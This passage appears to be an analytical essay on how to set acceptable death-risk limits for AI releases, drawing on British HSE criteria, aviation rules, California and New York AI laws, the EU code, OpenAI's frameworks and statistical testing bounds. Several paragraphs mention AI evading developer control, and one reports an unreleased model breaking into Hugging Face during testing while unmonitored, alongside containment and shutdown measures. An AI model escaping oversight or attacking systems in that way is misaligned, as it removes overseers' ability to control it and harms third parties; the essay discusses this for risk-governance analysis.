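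HSE recognises that a low average risk can still add up to an unacceptable total across a population. A low average also may not be enough to make a risk acceptable, as one of HSE's examples shows. Between 1994 and 1999, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, or roughly 38 people annually. This was below the level usually regarded as broadly acceptable, but the public remained concerned because some landlords skipped cheap safety checks and put their tenants, who were often young, at greater risk. HSE responded with firm enforcement and a publicity campaign.

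The rule about reasonable practicability would also affect the safeguard that removes Release A's fault but takes five minutes of each user's time. Across 100 million users, that comes to about 8.3 million hours. If an hour is worth $10 and a life $8 million, the safeguard costs $83 million a year and prevents deaths valued at $80 million, so it would narrowly fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. A developer who had to show that the cost was *grossly* disproportionate would find it harder to reject. But Release A's risk is a tenth of the broadly acceptable level, where HSE would usually regard a hazard as insignificant unless it caused public concern.

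HSE is stricter about new housing near chemical plants, advising against significant developments where an occupant's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of the upper limit for the public. One reason is that refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with making existing ones safer. The same reasoning favours a stricter limit before an AI system's release than after, since people lose more when a developer withdraws a system they have come to rely on than when it never releases the system.

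### Limits on the size of accidents

Limits on individual risk cannot distinguish Release A from Release C. To restrict large accidents, regulators use societal risk, the frequency of events that harm at least a given number of people. They often plot this frequency against the number of deaths on a frequency-number curve.

HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 people or more at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from the risks of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which Parliament discussed and ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

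The Netherlands long used a steeper guideline for industrial sites. It limited the yearly frequency of accidents killing N or more people to 0.001/N², starting at ten deaths. The limit was 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths and 1 in 10 million for 100. For 50 deaths it was 1 in 2.5 million, which is 500 times stricter than the British criterion. The guideline had a built-in aversion to catastrophe, because the permitted frequency fell with the square of the number killed.

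Neither rule would restrict Release A, however many users it had, because its victims die one at a time. Read literally, the British criterion also permits Release C, which has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 100 million people, because that chance is far below 1 in 5,000. If the criterion is extended so that the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 100 million deaths is 1 in 10 billion, and Release C exceeds it by a factor of 1,000. It exceeds the Dutch guideline's limit by a factor of a trillion. For accidents far larger than any chemical plant could cause, how one extends the curve therefore matters more than where it starts.

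### The life of a whole fleet

One aviation rule comes closer to limiting the total. American and European authorities require catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable", which they explain as so unlikely that nobody should expect one during the entire operating life of all aircraft of one type. A catastrophic failure is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

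The authorities also give a number, about one in a billion per flight hour, which they reached in three steps:

1. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about one in ten of these, or one per ten million hours.
3. If an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that would be catastrophic, each can have a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion per hour.

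Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly for 60,000 hours. For any single kind of failure at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.06. If there were 100 such kinds of failure, the expected number would be about six. The numerical rule restricts each kind of failure separately, so it doesn't by itself guarantee that the fleet will have no catastrophe.

The number transfers even less well to AI. If 1.2 billion people each use a system for an hour a week, they use it for about 62 billion hours a year. At a rate of one fatal failure per billion hours, about 62 people would die each year. A developer following the verbal rule instead would need a rate of no more than about 1.6 per trillion hours just to keep expected deaths to 0.1 a year.

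The verbal rule resembles ex post evaluation because it depends on whether anyone should expect the harm to occur anywhere in the fleet. An ex post contractualist would also compare a victim's loss with what other people would lose if the aircraft never flew, but the rule doesn't. HSE's individual limits omit this comparison too. The accident criteria give no weight to a person who dies alone, although on the contractualist view that person loses as much as someone who dies with 49 others.

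### Scattered deaths and the single-incident test

AI laws deal with the distribution of harm in a different way. California's law on the most capable AI models took effect on 1 January 2026. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

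- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a chatbot with 1.2 billion users contributes to 1,200 suicides a year, each after a separate conversation. That is more than 20 times the number of deaths in the definition, but no single incident causes more than one death. The law doesn't define "incident", so a lawyer might argue that a faulty update sent to every user is one. Even then, encouraging someone to end their life does not clearly match any of the three kinds of conduct. By contrast, a chemical weapon attack that killed 51 people would count if the model had given expert-level help.

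The law has lower thresholds for some reports. A developer must notify the state within 15 days if it loses control of a model and this injures even one person. This requirement doesn't cover a death that follows an ordinary conversation with a properly controlled chatbot.

This gap reflects the law's purpose of addressing dangers such as biological attacks and loss of control. California regulates some scattered harm separately. Its Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither law sets a maximum acceptable number of deaths. SB 53 requires large developers to define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, publish them and follow them.

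New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in amended form on 27 March 2026, closely tracks California's law but adds to it on matters such as penalties and oversight, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes, so it also leaves out scattered deaths. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

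Many separate deaths could count as a systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act, because its definition includes a model's reach and does not require a single incident. But the danger must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Deaths linked to a chatbot that agrees too readily with distressed users may not qualify, because less capable models might behave the same way.

The Act's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, also leaves the acceptable level of systemic risk to the developer. Each signatory defines its own criteria, which include measurable tiers of risk, and allows a safety margin. It should not proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. A company could satisfy these provisions with an individual limit, a cap on total deaths or a judgment about capabilities, and these approaches would permit very different releases.

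### How OpenAI decides what is acceptable

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's law and the European code. It lists four kinds of systemic risk: cyberattacks, weapons capable of mass harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Most of its tiers describe what a model can do. For example, a model is in the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

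OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm, allows for safety margins and makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out. It also records why it finds a risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. The acceptance criteria in OpenAI's framework include no maximum probability of harm or maximum number of deaths.

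Capability tiers are a reasonable way to deal with rare, very large harms, because a model that cannot help design a pathogen won't do so however many users it has. They are much less suited to deaths among distressed users, because any model that can hold a conversation has the relevant capability, and the danger depends on how often conversations go wrong and with which users.

Tiers also work only if a company estimates capabilities correctly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the older document that guides its release decisions, rules out deploying models that reach a "High" threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting that framework after one of its unreleased models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules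 after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped, because the company underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers containment during research, monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now takes place without an internet connection, and OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Stopping a model quickly can greatly reduce the damage from one large failure, but it does little about deaths that nobody connects to the system until months later.

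### Budgets that savings cannot buy off

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a way to choose between versions of an AI system without putting a price on the worst harms. RADE stands for "risk-adjusted deployment efficiency". The proposal separates failures with a reasonable price, such as a refund issued by mistake, from those that people can only rank by severity, such as a serious clinical error. It scores each version as

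U − λC,

where U is the expected value of the requests the system completes correctly, and λ converts costs into the same units. C is the expected cost of running the model, retrying failed requests, human review and failures that have a price.

Each kind of severe failure has a budget, meaning a maximum probability per request, and is left out of C. The developer discards any version that exceeds a budget before comparing scores. Suppose one version of a medical assistant is worth $500 million a year and makes severe errors in three of every million requests, while another is worth $300 million a year and makes them in one of every two million. If the budget is one in a million, the developer must choose the second version, even if the first were worth $50 billion.

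This resembles the contractualist's refusal to let many small benefits outweigh a grave loss, but the budgets are set per request rather than per person. If a system answers three billion requests a day, a budget of one severe failure per billion requests allows about 1,100 a year. Someone who makes 50 requests a year faces a risk of 1 in 20 million, while someone who makes 5,000 faces a risk of 1 in 200,000. To cap severe failures at K a year, a developer would have to set the budget at K divided by the yearly number of requests, and tighten it as use grows. To limit each person's risk, the developer would need to track the heaviest users separately.

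Another weakness of RADE is that it gives a version no credit for being safer than the budget requires. If two versions both meet the budget, RADE picks the one with the higher score, even if that version is worth only a dollar more and makes twice as many severe errors. HSE's requirement to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable would deal with this, and a developer could apply it after checking the budget and before comparing scores.

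Hard budgets can also exclude systems that prevent more deaths than they cause. Suppose a medical assistant would prevent 100 deaths a year and cause ten, but its budget allows only five. RADE excludes it, although 90 more people will die each year without it. The developer could instead set the budget for *net* deaths, which would still prevent financial savings from justifying a death. But this would treat causing a death as equivalent to failing to prevent one, and people who distinguish morally between killing and failing to save would object.

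### What a trial without deaths can establish

A limit is useful only if someone can check whether a system meets it. Suppose n users try a system for a year and none dies because of it. If each user's risk is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So, with 95% confidence, p is at most about 3/n. If one user dies, this upper bound rises to about 4.7/n.

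A trial with 10,000 users shows only that the risk is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 3,000 times the risk in Release A. The table shows how many users would have to go a year without a death to establish different limits for a system with 100 million users.

| Limit to establish | Highest risk per user | Users needed for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, for a benefit of one hour | 1 in 350,000 | 1 million |
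| HSE's broadly acceptable level | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| At most ten expected deaths | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| At most a 1% chance of any death | 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion |

A cap of K expected deaths requires a trial with 3N/K users. When K is less than three, the trial has to be larger than the release. A limit of q on the chance of any death requires about 3N/q users, so a trial can never establish it before release. A trial of fixed size can establish a limit for any number of users only if the limit doesn't depend on N, as with the ex ante contractualist's limit and the ex post prioritarian's.

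Even the smaller trials are harder than the formula suggests. Participants must resemble later users, and someone has to identify which deaths the system caused. At the average background risk of 1 in 100 a year that HSE cites, about 30,000 of three million participants would die of other causes during the trial. The formula also assumes that users' risks are independent. In Release C, all users share one possible failure, so a million users surviving the year provides no more evidence than one user surviving it. To rule out a yearly risk above 1 in 10 million, the developer would have to watch the system for 30 million years.

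A developer can release a system in stages, but the bound limits how fast the number of users can grow. If n users complete a year without a death, a next stage with g times as many users could have up to 3g expected deaths. On the most pessimistic estimate the evidence allows, a tenfold expansion would cause 30 deaths. To keep that estimate at ten, the developer could multiply the number of users by only about 3.3 at each stage. If the developer judged each stage only by the one before, growing from 10,000 users to 100 million would take about eight year-long stages.

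The bound describes what a trial can rule out by itself, but engineers may have other evidence that the true risk is much lower. Regulators, for example, certify new aircraft without billions of hours of test flights. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. Such arguments are harder to make for AI because different models, and copies of one model, often make the same mistakes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes structured, evidence-based arguments about risk as a goal the company is working towards, and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

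In their 2025 work on rare model behaviours, Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that each query would produce a dangerous response, instead of recording only whether it did. Suppose none of 10,000 queries produces such a response. A pass-or-fail test would treat them all alike, even though one might have had a 1 in 100 chance of producing it and another a 1 in a billion chance. They found that the largest estimated probability grew predictably as they sampled more queries. By extending this trend, they could forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

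A forecast based on 10,000 test queries would cover ten million queries, about five minutes of traffic for a system that answers three billion requests a day. The test queries also have to resemble those that people will send. Because the method forecasts responses rather than injuries, it works best where the response itself is dangerous, as with instructions for a weapon, and less well where harm builds up over months of conversation with one person.

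Regulators also have to decide how much testing to require. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) discusses this question for the European Union, where providers have had to evaluate systemic risks since August 2025. Under EU law, a required test must be informative and no more burdensome than an equally informative alternative, and its burden must not clearly outweigh its value. The paper suggests starting with tests that require few resources, since a model that clearly fails a simplified hacking task is unlikely to succeed at a real attack, and moving to more demanding tests if the results are worrying or inconclusive.

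Mougan and colleagues list the number of potential users among the early signs of risk that could guide the choice of test. The formulas above support this if the regulator wants to cap total deaths, because the trial then has to grow with N. Under an ex ante limit, the number of users doesn't change how safe the system must be, but it may still affect how much testing is proportionate, since a large trial is easier to justify when 1.2 billion people will benefit from the result. Mougan and colleagues conclude that scientists can inform the balance between information and burden, but that striking it requires a normative judgment.

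### Splitting one product into many

A cap on expected deaths per product gives a developer a reason to split its products. Suppose the cap is ten deaths a year, and a system with 1.2 billion users would cause 1,000. The developer could sell the same system under 100 names, each with 12 million users and ten expected deaths. Every product would meet the cap, but the expected total would still be 1,000. Splitting would also weaken a limit on the chance of any death, much as separate county decisions did in Steuwer's polluted water case. It wouldn't affect an ex ante limit, which doesn't include N.

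The obvious remedy is to count related products together. For its accident criterion, HSE assesses all the chemical units that one company controls at one location as a single activity. The California Legislature uses a similar rule to define large developers, adding affiliates' revenues to a company's own. A regulator could likewise apply a single annual cap to everything a company builds on one model, including later versions.

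The total number of expected deaths allowed would still depend on how many companies there are. Ten companies serving 120 million people each could together cause 100 expected deaths, while one company serving all 1.2 billion could cause only ten. If the ten companies merged, their combined service could exceed the cap even though no user's risk had changed. The regulator could set a total for the whole industry and divide it among companies in proportion to their users, but that amounts to setting the same individual risk limit for every user.

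Splitting one product into 100 is sometimes an improvement, because a single flaw is less likely to affect all the users at once if the products use independently built models. A limit on the size of accidents rewards a developer for building independent models but not for releasing the same model under 100 names, so it is harder to evade by relabelling than a cap on expected deaths.

### Users who accept different risks

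The ex ante limit b/L assumes that a user cares only about her expected loss of life. People don't generally evaluate risks this way. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe three bets with the same expected value of 4.5:

- a coin toss to win 10 or lose 1
- a coin toss to win 1,000,010 or lose 1,000,001
- a one in a million chance to win 5.5 million, and otherwise a loss of 1.

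Nearly everyone would regard these as very different bets. Laboratory experiments and observed economic behaviour also suggest that most people are at least somewhat risk-averse in most situations.

Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, shows how this could change the limit. A person values a gamble by taking the value of its worst outcome and adding the possible improvement multiplied by a function of the probability of that improvement. If the function is the square, a probability 1 − p of surviving counts as (1 − p)², which is about 1 − 2p when p is small. The person treats the risk of death as if it were twice as high, so an hour's benefit justifies a risk of only about 1 in 700,000 instead of 1 in 350,000. With the tenth power, the limit would be about 1 in 3.5 million.

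Other people ignore very small probabilities. A user who does this would accept Release A for any benefit at all, but the developer, like the traffic authority in James's example, cannot ignore the risk.

People may also put a special value on certainty. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble that offers a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. These two preferences together are inconsistent with expected utility theory. If people think about safety in the same way, some would give up more time for a safeguard that eliminates the risk of a fault than for one that reduces a larger risk by the same amount.

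A single limit for everyone therefore has to be based on some particular attitude to risk. If every user must have better prospects with the system than without it, the most cautious user's attitude sets the limit for everyone. If the limit follows the average attitude, she can object that the developer is exposing her to a risk she would not have chosen. If users can decline the system or switch off its risky features, and the developer tells them the risk, each can apply her own limit. This is a good reason to offer the five-minute safeguard in Release A as a setting, but it doesn't settle what the default should be for people who never look at their settings.

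Clatterbuck and colleagues consider a related choice for AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. In their example, Nate and Kate agree about how good two restaurants are and how likely each is to have a table. Nate tries the better one, though it may be full, and Kate goes to the mediocre one, where she is sure of a table. On the "proxy" model, an AI assistant would copy each user's attitude to risk. On the "off-the-shelf tool" model, the developer would set the assistant's attitude to risk or heavily restrict it.

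The proxy model fits ex ante evaluation well when only the user can be harmed, but badly when an assistant endangers other people, for instance by choosing a fast driving style for a reckless owner. A pedestrian has her own attitude to risk, and the owner's willingness to gamble gives her no reason to accept more danger. HSE makes a similar distinction when it allows workers ten times the risk it allows members of the public who have a risk imposed on them.
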